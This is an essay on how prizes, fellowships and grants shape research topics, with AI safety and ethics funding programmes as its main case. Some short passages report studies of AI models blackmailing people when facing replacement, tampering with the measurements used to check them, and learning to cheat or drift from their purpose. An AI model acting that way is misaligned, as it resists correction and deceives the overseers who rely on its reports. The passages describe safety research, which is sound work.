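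The two studies can both be right, because Jin and colleagues counted new papers and people in broad topics, while Reschke and colleagues counted citations of old papers in neighbourhoods of little more than 100 papers. Although neither study tests this directly, a prize for a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity might lead more students to start studying the insides of models and fewer to try to build a rival detector.

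### What winners do next

Prizes may also influence what winners work on next, and not necessarily in the direction the jury admired. The Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, goes to two to four people every four years, none of them much over 40. Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared 47 medallists with 43 "contenders", mathematicians who had won other major prizes and whose early work was heavily cited.

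The Fields Medal's age limit and four-year cycle make winning it partly a matter of luck. One newspaper reported that Oded Schramm would almost certainly have won if he had been born about three weeks later.

Medallists and contenders both published three or four papers a year before the medal. Afterwards, the medallists' output fell by about 24% relative to the contenders'. The medallists also moved into unfamiliar fields. Borjas and Doran divided mathematics into 73 fields and treated a field as unfamiliar if it was neither one of a mathematician's two main fields nor closely related to them. Before the medal, papers in unfamiliar fields made up about 5% of each group's output. The share later rose to 25% for medallists and 10% for contenders, so the medal seems to account for 15 points of the medallists' 20-point rise.

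Wandering takes time. Borjas and Doran estimate that a paper in an unfamiliar field took about 0.2 years longer to produce. At four papers a year, an extra 15 points means 0.6 more such papers a year:

0.15 × 4 × 0.2 years = 0.12 years

That is 12% of the medallist's time, or about half of the fall in output. The other half may be leisure, travel or speeches.

Researchers who publish fewer papers after winning a prize are not necessarily doing less valuable work. After his Fields Medal, Stephen Smale took up oscillators such as pendulums and springs. A young physicist thought the topic absurdly elementary, but Smale went on to build the mathematical foundation of chaos theory.

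The sample is tiny, and some of the contenders qualified through prizes that people usually win late in life, which could favour those who stayed productive. Borjas and Doran got similar results when they left those prizes out. If jurors can spot who will do good work in future, medallists would tend to do better than contenders even without the medal, so the true fall may be larger. The bigger doubt is whether the result applies elsewhere, since mathematicians need no laboratory and few awards give as much freedom as a Fields Medal. The medal comes with only about $15,000, so that freedom must come mostly from its prestige.

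### Paying for freedom

Some funders deliberately give researchers the freedom to change direction. In the 2000s, HHMI appointed its investigators for five years at a time and usually renewed them at least once. Its first review was lenient, and investigators could drop a project that wasn't working. A standard NIH grant paid for a specified project for three to five years, and a failed project put renewal at risk.

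Researchers don't always follow grant reviewers' advice about what to study. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop one of his three proposed projects, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway and later shared a Nobel Prize for the result. But he would have lost his funding if it had failed, and most scientists probably take such advice.

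Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI investigators, then compared how each group's output changed. A blog post by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009), lists 73 investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 and 393 prizewinners, whose work was tracked through 2006.

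HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% for citations. They also produced 35% more "flops", papers with fewer citations than their least cited earlier paper, after adjusting for the papers' age. Azoulay and colleagues read the flops as a sign of riskier research. But flops rose only about as much as total output, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, which weakens that evidence. Still, if the investigators had simply been getting better at research, that share should have fallen.

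The change in subject matter is more direct evidence of steering. After their appointments, HHMI investigators worked under newer keywords than the comparison scientists did, and moved further from their own earlier keywords. The investigators chose these new directions themselves.

HHMI doesn't appoint people at random, and its committees may have picked researchers who were already about to do remarkable work. The appointment also brings prestige, talented colleagues and probably better students, so the long contract may not have caused the difference. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH* calls the effect "huge" and perhaps too good to be true, and doubts that the model would work beyond a narrow elite.

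### What it costs to choose the topic

Other grants aim to draw researchers to a particular subject. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied NIH competitions that each set aside money, typically $2 million to $3 million, for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets.

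*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary of the research for general readers, reports that winners of the money published more than losers and that the winners' papers moved closer to the target subject. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers used scientists' decisions about whether to enter funding competitions to estimate how much money it takes to get them to change direction. Someone who skips a generous competition on an unfamiliar subject but enters a smaller one close to their own work reveals how much they dislike switching. A change in direction of one standard deviation discouraged entry as much as a fourfold increase in funding encouraged it.

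One standard deviation is quite a small change. In Myers's illustration, a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys could next test either a dengue vaccine in monkeys or a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and the difference between those two choices is roughly one standard deviation. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early version of the study that put the cost of such a change at an extra $1 million a year. Changes in direction of 30% are common in the data, and Myers estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million to make one, which is more than any of the usual NIH grants provides.

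Moving to a new topic can require new equipment, and single instruments often cost more than $100,000. Specialised knowledge is harder to replace, and scientists also like the subjects they have chosen. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that similarity to past work affects whether a scientist applies far more than money does.

The dollar figures depend on a model of how scientists weigh up competitions, and they cover the cost of running a laboratory, so they aren't directly comparable with a fellow's stipend. The NIH also uses these competitions to fill gaps that scientists have neglected, and steering people towards a subject they already find attractive might cost less. Myers found that targeted competitions attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the additional cost.

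Myers notes that almost no major funder pays scientists simply to switch research topics. Mentored fellowships in AI safety come close to doing so.

### What to expect from each form of reward

A contest will probably attract mostly people who already work near its subject, and newcomers who have little to give up. SafeBench rewarded established teams, and ARC's ELK contest drew many newcomers to a problem they could learn in about 30 hours, so neither needed specialists to retrain. A $5,000 prize alone is unlikely to keep anyone on a topic if even a multimillion-dollar competition changes what its winners study for only four or five years. This prediction is based on evidence from grants because there is little direct evidence on contests. *Innovation Inducement Prizes*, a review of the research, argues that careful evaluations are still needed.

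A recognition award can plausibly make a topic grow, but funders should expect much less than 40% growth. Some of the 40% probably reflects juries picking topics that would have grown anyway, and few AI awards are as well known as the Turing Award or the other prizes in the study. Best-paper awards at conferences are promising because they honour recent work and stay within one field. They should help a topic grow mainly by attracting students and others choosing their first topic, but the winners may use their new reputation to move to a different one.

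Mentored fellowships have the best chance of moving people to new topics, because they reach people who have not yet specialised. The mentor usually sets the topic, so a change during the programme is almost automatic and is little evidence of a lasting move. A better test is whether fellows still work on the topic after four or five years, when Myers's grant winners had drifted back. Fellows might drift less if they take jobs in their new subject, whereas an NIH grant winner still has the old laboratory. MATS could check this by recording the topics of its alumni's papers as well as their employers.

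Multi-year fellowships suit a funder who wants new research directions and doesn't mind which ones. Like HHMI appointments, Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 grants back established researchers for several years, though the grants are shorter and much smaller. They suit a funder who wants more research on one specific problem less well, because fellows may use their freedom to study something else.

### What may be different about AI

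AI researchers can usually change topic more easily than biologists. They can rent processors by the hour and run many experiments on models that anyone can download, so someone who moves from image recognition to monitoring AI agents keeps most of their tools and skills. This should make it easier for rewards to move them to new topics, though a philosopher or lawyer who wants to do technical work would have much more to learn.

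High pay in industry makes small rewards less likely to change what researchers work on. The American Philosophical Association's $10,000 prize is worth less than three weeks of an Anthropic fellow's stipend, and a permanent job pays far more. An award may matter to an AI researcher mainly because it helps them get such a job, and the employer then has more influence over their topic than the jury did. Companies that hire for a topic may therefore draw more people into it than any prize does.

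Awards probably have a larger effect because the field is young. Reschke and colleagues found that the effect on neighbours turned positive in the least noticed 20% to 30% of fields, where one person's success seems to have drawn attention to the neighbours too. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang likewise found a larger boost when a paper's quality was uncertain and when the winner had relatively low status. These conditions fit an obscure safety topic with a junior winner well, but not language model research in general, which already gets wide attention.

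Fast publication could make any effect visible within months. It could also shorten the effect, since an award that takes a year to decide may honour a topic that researchers have already left. Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom*, using a model of scientific competition, that the most promising projects attract the most entrants, who then hurry to avoid being beaten. A prize that makes a safety problem fashionable could likewise increase the number of papers about it but lower their quality.

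The rapid pace of AI research also makes it harder to measure whether rewards move researchers to new topics. Jin and colleagues could match topics on ten years of earlier growth, but many current safety topics are less than ten years old. Even two topics that had grown at the same rate up to 2022 might have been a poor match a year later if ChatGPT's release drew thousands of new researchers to only one of them.

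## Checking which AI safety and ethics topics the rewards have favoured

Most safety topics are too new for a comparison like Jin and colleagues'. But funders announce which topics they want studied, and conferences publish the papers researchers then write, so we can at least look in both for signs that the rewards steered research.

### What the calls ask for

The table below counts the topics in the calls of four safety programmes: MATS, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Alignment Project. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads the Alignment Project with money from governments, companies and philanthropies. The project's eleven topics come from UK AISI's 2025 *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, but the institute announced the winners in 2026.

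For comparison, the table includes three programmes on AI and society. The Center for AI Safety's *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026) is for scholars of economics, law, international relations and related subjects. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the Systemic Safety Grants, which aim to help society cope with failures of AI in areas such as finance and health care. Microsoft's *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms* describes the AI Economy Institute, a company programme that studies work, jobs, education, productivity and opportunity.

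Technical topics concern AI systems themselves, and sociotechnical ones concern the people, institutions or laws around them.

| Programme | Topics listed | Technical | Sociotechnical | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Anthropic, January 2027 cohort | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Four safety programmes together | 31 | 22 | 3 | 6 |
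| AI and Society Fellowship | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Systemic Safety Grants | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI Economy Institute | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The six topics in the safety lists that are hard to classify are MATS's biosecurity and founding tracks, Anthropic's research on model welfare (whether AI systems can be harmed), OpenAI's "high-severity misuse domains", and the Alignment Project's sections on cognitive science and economic theory. Even if all six were counted as sociotechnical, technical topics would outnumber the rest by more than two to one. None of the 31 topics mentions discrimination or labour, though OpenAI's "ethics" could cover both.

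Counting topics is crude, because whoever writes a call can divide a subject into as many parts as they like. MATS lists "Empirical" as a single track, but it includes 37 of the 62 different streams that MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* names for winter 2027. Some streams appear in several tracks. Of the 62, 42 (68%) are in at least one of the three technical tracks and 16 (26%) are in policy or strategy, with one in both groups and five in neither. Streams also take different numbers of fellows, so the shares of places may differ from the shares of streams.

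Anthropic's wider programme has broadened in more than one direction. USC Viterbi (2026), a university careers service, lists five tracks for the January cohort. One covers economics and policy. Two others, on reinforcement learning and on the performance of machine learning systems, sound more like general engineering than safety.

OpenAI's call names both ethics and privacy, but its privacy topic is "privacy-preserving safety methods", a technical subject. OpenAI welcomes applicants from social science and is especially interested in empirically grounded, technically strong work, which could leave philosophers unsure whether to apply.

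Outsiders can't yet test OpenAI's call against the projects it chose, because OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of its fellows or their subjects. If each fellow were equally likely to work on any of the call's seven priorities, a cohort of 20 would include about three people working on ethics, with only a 5% chance of none. OpenAI never promised an even division, but a cohort of that size with no ethics project would suggest that the call's mention of ethics meant little.

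### What the Alignment Project chose

We know more about the Alignment Project's choices. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, an average of about £450,000 each from the £27 million available.

Public project descriptions give some idea of the range. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, describes one project on models that learn to cheat or drift from their purpose and another on failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Stanford MS&E describes a mathematical model of how training produces a dangerous system and a study of what data an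 AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

All six are technical. The seventh, by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, is partly sociotechnical because it also concerns the rules and institutions around AI systems. The institute and the winners' employers chose to publicise these examples, so they may not be typical. But UK AISI has published the full list of winners, which anyone could classify.

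UK AISI openly tried to steer research, saying that it concentrated on areas the safety community underrates. It arranged its agenda by academic discipline so that newcomers could find questions suited to them. It also admits that many of its questions concern "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do) because its own teams and collaborators had worked on that. A funder can favour its own subjects unintentionally because it can describe them in more detail. UK AISI did accept proposals outside its list.

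Funding is more likely to have changed what Bergemann and Morris study than what LawZero does, since LawZero already existed to build safe AI. They may not stay in the field, though, because Myers found that targeted grants changed scientists' subjects for only four to five years. The Amii researchers have money for one year, with an option for a second. In early 2026, UK AISI said that a second round would open that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely that year. Researchers who have just moved into alignment may have to return to their old field for their next grant.

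The institute has put much less money into research on society. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announces 20 Systemic Safety Grants of up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most. The Alignment Project had nearly seven times as much, but much of that came from other funders, so the gap reflects more than the institute's priorities.

### What happened to three contest topics

Eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of the ELK contest, became a line of research. In late 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues published a method for finding knowledge in a language model without using any correct answers. The method searches the model's internal activity for a pattern that, like truth, has opposite values for a statement and its negation.

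Researchers at Google DeepMind later showed that other patterns pass the same test, including one that tracks the opinion of a character in the text. ARC had raised a similar worry in its diamond vault example, where the reporter might learn what a viewer would believe instead of what is true. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, then built tests in which a model can tamper with the measurements people use to check it, as the thief does with the camera.

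ARC now works on a mathematical approach to explaining how neural networks behave, according to its MATS stream description. Work on ELK continued after the contest, but we can't tell from this what the contest contributed. ARC had published a long report on ELK shortly before the contest, and researchers who never considered entering could have taken up the problem after reading it.

Inverse scaling fared less well, because performance on many of the winning tasks recovered in larger models. The idea returned in 2025, when Aryo Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which a model does worse the longer it reasons. One of those colleagues, Ethan Perez, had helped organise the Inverse Scaling Prize and co-written the paper on it. He was already interested in the subject, so the 2025 work is little evidence that the prize drew researchers to it.

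Researchers had published the founding papers on goal misgeneralisation before the AI Alignment Awards offered prizes for progress on it. In the best-known example, an agent that had learned to collect a coin at the end of a game level kept running to the end after researchers moved the coin. Related research continues, often under other names. One of Amii's two projects, on models that move away from their original purpose, uses the term "emergent misalignment". A search for "goal misgeneralisation" would miss that project, and a broader search would also find a lot of research that the contest did not influence.

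Even a precise count of papers on a contest topic would need to be compared with the growth of safety research as a whole. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while the overall number of papers per year nearly tripled. These figures imply that safety papers increased roughly 37-fold, from about 35 to about 1,290. A contest topic could therefore have grown tenfold over the same period and still have become a smaller share of safety research.

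Organisers also tend to choose problems that already interest people, so research on contest topics might have grown unusually fast without a prize. To test a prize's effect, a funder could choose at random between two equally attractive problems, run a contest on the chosen one, and count papers on both for five years using definitions written in advance. Several funders would have to pool their results, because a single influential paper could skew the result for one pair of topics.

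### What safety and ethics papers cover

Silva and Oduro tested their view that safety research doesn't deal with harm to Black people, and stated beforehand which results would count against that view. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in the abstract, none made it central, and none named Black communities. Of 254 papers that did focus on race, only three described racial harm as a safety problem.

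More than half of those 254 papers appeared at three ethics conferences. Such papers made up about 8% of all papers at those conferences, compared with less than 0.2% at the seven general ones. A researcher who works on racial harm therefore has very few conferences where they can hope to win a best-paper award.

Some of Silva and Oduro's other results depend on their definitions. They report that 11% of safety papers and 78% of ethics papers mention harms that affect society directly. But they defined ethics as research on the harms AI causes to people and groups, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe in highly capable systems. Each paper could have only one label, so a study of racial bias in a chatbot's safety filter might well have counted as ethics. These choices made a large gap almost inevitable, but they don't explain as well why so few safety papers mention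 race at all.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), by contrast, reviewed mainly peer-reviewed safety papers and found much research on practical problems with existing systems, such as resistance to attacks and interpretability. Silva and Oduro put work on the robustness of narrow or deployed systems in a separate category. Much of the disagreement about whether safety research neglects present-day problems is therefore about which papers count as safety research.

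Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also argue that tying safety too closely to human extinction can put off researchers who approach the subject differently. Contest rules can make this worse. The first AI Alignment Prize, for example, excluded work on the dangers of existing systems, so a medical software specialist's research on those dangers was ineligible.

Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of pure safety papers (2,874) and pure ethics papers (2,959), but only 609 that used the vocabulary of both. Just 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two fields. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations that stayed within one field rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. This suggests that a funder who wants to connect the fields could start by supporting a few hundred people who already work in both. It doesn't show that the connection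 between safety and ethics is unusually fragile, because any network would weaken if it lost its best-connected members.

Ahmed and colleagues studied how AI safety researchers come to agree on what matters, which paper counts can't show. Their study of the field's culture includes prize competitions. In Silva and Oduro's summary, they describe a community united by its methods, its overlapping funders and its concern with long-term and catastrophic risks. It also has its own vocabulary and trusted sources.

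The ELK contest shows how a prize can build a shared research culture. Entrants had to read ARC's report, adopt its vocabulary and think of a method that would survive its counterexamples. Even those who won nothing practised thinking about AI as ARC does. This isn't necessarily sinister, since doctoral students learn their supervisors' priorities in a similar way, but people who share assumptions may not notice what those assumptions leave out. A fellowship could measure its influence by asking fellows, before and after the programme, which problems they think matter most and how likely they think a catastrophe is.

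### Whether funders narrow the questions

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), compare large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which paid for academic research partly to protect its reputation. They argue that company grants improve the companies' image, influence what individual scientists plan to study and help companies find sympathetic academics. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft (2022) apply a similar argument to the FAccT conference. They see in AI fairness research the same conflict of interest that has long worried people in medicine, where companies pay for evaluations of their own products.

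In a 2022 essay in *Wired*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that wealthy supporters of effective altruism had used their money to set priorities for AI research, at the expense of people whom existing systems already harm. Gebru had left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Gebru and Émile Torres later traced the safety movement's ideas to eugenics. That history may explain why some researchers want nothing to do with the movement, but it doesn't show whether a particular fellowship changed what anyone studied.

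A funder can narrow the questions researchers study without rejecting any proposals. Silva and Oduro point to the frameworks in which companies say when they would restrict a dangerous model. Nearly all concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most contain nothing that would make a company act on racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Companies need tests for the dangers in their frameworks, so researchers who build those tests plausibly find funding and readers more easily, though Silva and Oduro didn't test whether the frameworks changed what researchers wrote.

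The terms of some programmes are more direct evidence. Anthropic's fellows work on questions that match the company's research priorities. A 2026 OpenAI grant programme for research on teenagers' development may favour projects that involve ChatGPT, as well as research on underrepresented groups and evidence useful to regulators. Its panel of judges includes OpenAI's own experts.

Anthropic has also funded research on AI's economic effects, with grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for projects of up to six months. By comparison, an Anthropic fellow's stipend and computing budget total about $127,000 over four months. For the grants, Anthropic mainly wanted economists with strong quantitative skills. Companies do fund sociotechnical research, but this scheme suited an economist with a dataset much better than a sociologist who needed a year of interviews.

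Company funding doesn't always produce results that flatter the company. Anthropic describes a project in which its fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated offices. When the models faced replacement or a conflict of goals, those from several companies resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. Anthropic publicised these unflattering findings, but they also supported its view that AI is dangerous and needs more safety research. A fellow's paper arguing that Anthropic should stop training larger models would be a better test of the company's tolerance of criticism.

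MATS offers a little evidence that topics can stay the same when the sponsors change. In summer 2026, researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organisations offered projects in a "megastream". The autumn description has an "Anthropic stream" instead, but its text is almost identical and its list of topics is the same. The topics seem to be shared across a research community that spans these organisations, so no single company needed to impose them.

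Roytburg and Miller discuss another possible reason for the bias towards technical topics. Many engineers complain that appeals to "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into changes to a model. Whether or not that complaint is fair, a funder who wants a benchmark or a paper within months will tend to favour questions that a fellow can answer by running experiments, so even one with no political preference could end up with a similar list of topics.

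OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the company's reasons for putting $7.5 million into the Alignment Project. OpenAI says no single organisation can make advanced AI safe, and that it wants to support ideas people can pursue outside the leading labs. Computer Weekly quotes Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, on the need for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

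Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI says its money doesn't influence which projects win. This is quite believable for the first round, because UK AISI had already published its topics and didn't announce OpenAI's support until it announced the winners. Anthropic and Amazon had backed the project from the start. OpenAI's claim would be harder to believe for a later round if UK AISI knew when it wrote the call that it would need OpenAI's money again.

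People have been more suspicious of OpenAI's own fellowship. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that the announcement came hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. The timing looks bad, but OpenAI must have started planning a 21-week programme with mentors and offices before the report came out. A more serious concern is that fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they can't replace a team that had it.

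### The pull of laboratory jobs

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, argues that MATS's incentives push it towards preparing people for machine learning jobs at the companies that have the most money and offer some of the best-paid jobs in the world. He thinks these jobs attract applicants and mentors who care mainly about machine learning skill, so MATS gets better at supplying the labs and worse at finding people who think hard about why AI might be dangerous. He claimed that half of the fellows at the end of a recent programme couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human existence.

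Ryan Kidd of MATS rejected that figure, based on personal experience. Neither had survey evidence. MATS could ask fellows in each cohort to explain the risk in a paragraph, then have people who don't know which cohort each writer was in grade the answers.

Habryka and Kidd agree on much of what has changed. Kidd accepts that many mentors now care mainly about doing research, usually in machine learning, and that fellows spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy. Kidd considers this an improvement. MATS has moved from theoretical to empirical research, and many technical mentors, including most of those Habryka admires, believe fellows can learn strategy on the job. MATS had also offered workshops and reading groups on strategy, but few fellows showed much interest.

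Kidd's evidence that fellows are getting better is less persuasive. Kidd said that mentors' ratings had consistently risen, but they were almost flat over four cohorts in the analyses of MATS's selection process. Higher ratings wouldn't answer Habryka's criticism, because mentors who want machine learning skill would rate fellows who have it highly. The formula that scores applicants reinforces this preference, since it gives less weight to experience that is distant from the streams they choose. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows went on to work there, so applicants to any such programme have good reason to practise what the labs test.

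One mentor who looked at the posters at the end of a MATS programme thought most of the projects were shallow. The mentor partly blamed career incentives, because a fellow benefits most from a finished project that an employer can recognise, even if the mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. That mentor has since chosen fellows who would be happy to think for the whole programme without producing much. This experiment is easy to run, and it is worth following up to see what those fellows do next.

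MATS widened its range in autumn 2026 by adding biosecurity and founding tracks. Habryka, a critic of MATS, is listed as a winter 2027 mentor in the founding and strategy tracks. MATS says the strategy track covers questions such as competition between countries and how institutions might adapt to advanced AI.

Counting tracks exaggerates the change, though. Three of the five tracks MATS had in winter 2024–25 (oversight and control, evaluations, and interpretability) would now mostly belong under "Empirical". Governance and strategy used to share a track and now have one each.

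In that winter's selection, MATS also gave special attention to specialist advisers when it considered mentors for neglected areas. But governance received a smaller share of the fellows than of the mentors. A programme that wants to protect a neglected subject should therefore reserve places for fellows as well as mentors.

### Safeguards a programme can adopt

Mixed funding makes it harder for any one donor to dictate terms. The Alignment Project has 16 backers, four of them technology companies. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, so the project could continue if OpenAI withdrew. But all 16 presumably joined because they care about alignment, so they have little reason to press for different topics. To cover a wider range of topics, a programme would need donors with different priorities, such as a safety philanthropy and a civil rights foundation.

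An outside manager can also protect a fund from its donors' influence, but only while that manager keeps operating. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies paid for the AI Safety Fund, which the independent Meridian Institute ran at first. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the institute announced its closure in June 2025. The forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, then took over the fund and decided to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent problems. Those projects may have been sound, but funders should name a second independent manager in the original agreement.

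Outside juries can also have conflicts of interest. UK AISI lists Yoshua Bengio among seven expert advisers who guide the Alignment Project's direction, and LawZero, which Bengio founded, won one of the project's grants. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and nothing suggests that Bengio influenced the decision. Still, UK AISI could prevent doubts by saying which advisers, if any, had links to applicants and how it kept them out of decisions about those applicants. Jurors from other fields would also help, provided they can judge the research.

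Letting fellows choose their own projects should weaken the influence of both funders and mentors. The amount of choice varies a lot, even within MATS. Among eight of its autumn 2026 streams, mentors set the direction in two and offered a short list of projects in another two. In three more, mentors worked out projects with the fellows or let them propose ideas, and in the last, the fellow had wide freedom. The Center for AI Safety lets its AI and Society fellows define their own research, though it is particularly keen on projects that produce something within three to six months.

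Some evidence for this safeguard comes from biology, where HHMI investigators moved further from their old subjects than similar scientists did. But those investigators had years of secure funding. A fellow with three months and no job lined up, even if free to choose any topic, may pick the one most likely to get them hired by a lab.

Funders can also support programmes run by people whom existing programmes overlook. Mírian Silva did most of the work for *Whose Safety?* on a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics. The study might have happened without the fellowship, but few mentors in MATS's empirical track seem likely to have proposed its question. Mozilla's embedded fellowships take a similar approach by letting the host organisation set the problem.

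The easiest safeguard is for a programme to publish what it funds. SPAR, which pairs newcomers with mentors for part-time research, lists 137 projects on its website with tags such as "AI control" and "mechanistic interpretability". Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) likewise groups the recipients of $16.6 million by research direction.

Such lists would be more useful if they also covered rejected applications. Suppose 5% of the Alignment Project's grants went to sociotechnical work. If 5% of its 800 applications were also sociotechnical, the reviewers would not have caused the imbalance, and UK AISI should look at how it wrote the call for applications. If 20% of the applications were sociotechnical, it should look at its reviewers. UK AISI could publish these totals without naming rejected applicants.

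Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these safeguards changes the topics researchers study. UK AISI is well placed to try, because its Challenge Fund already asks applicants for research that would not otherwise happen. It could add a few grants for questions outside its published list, have a separate jury choose the recipients, and compare what the two groups are working on five years later.
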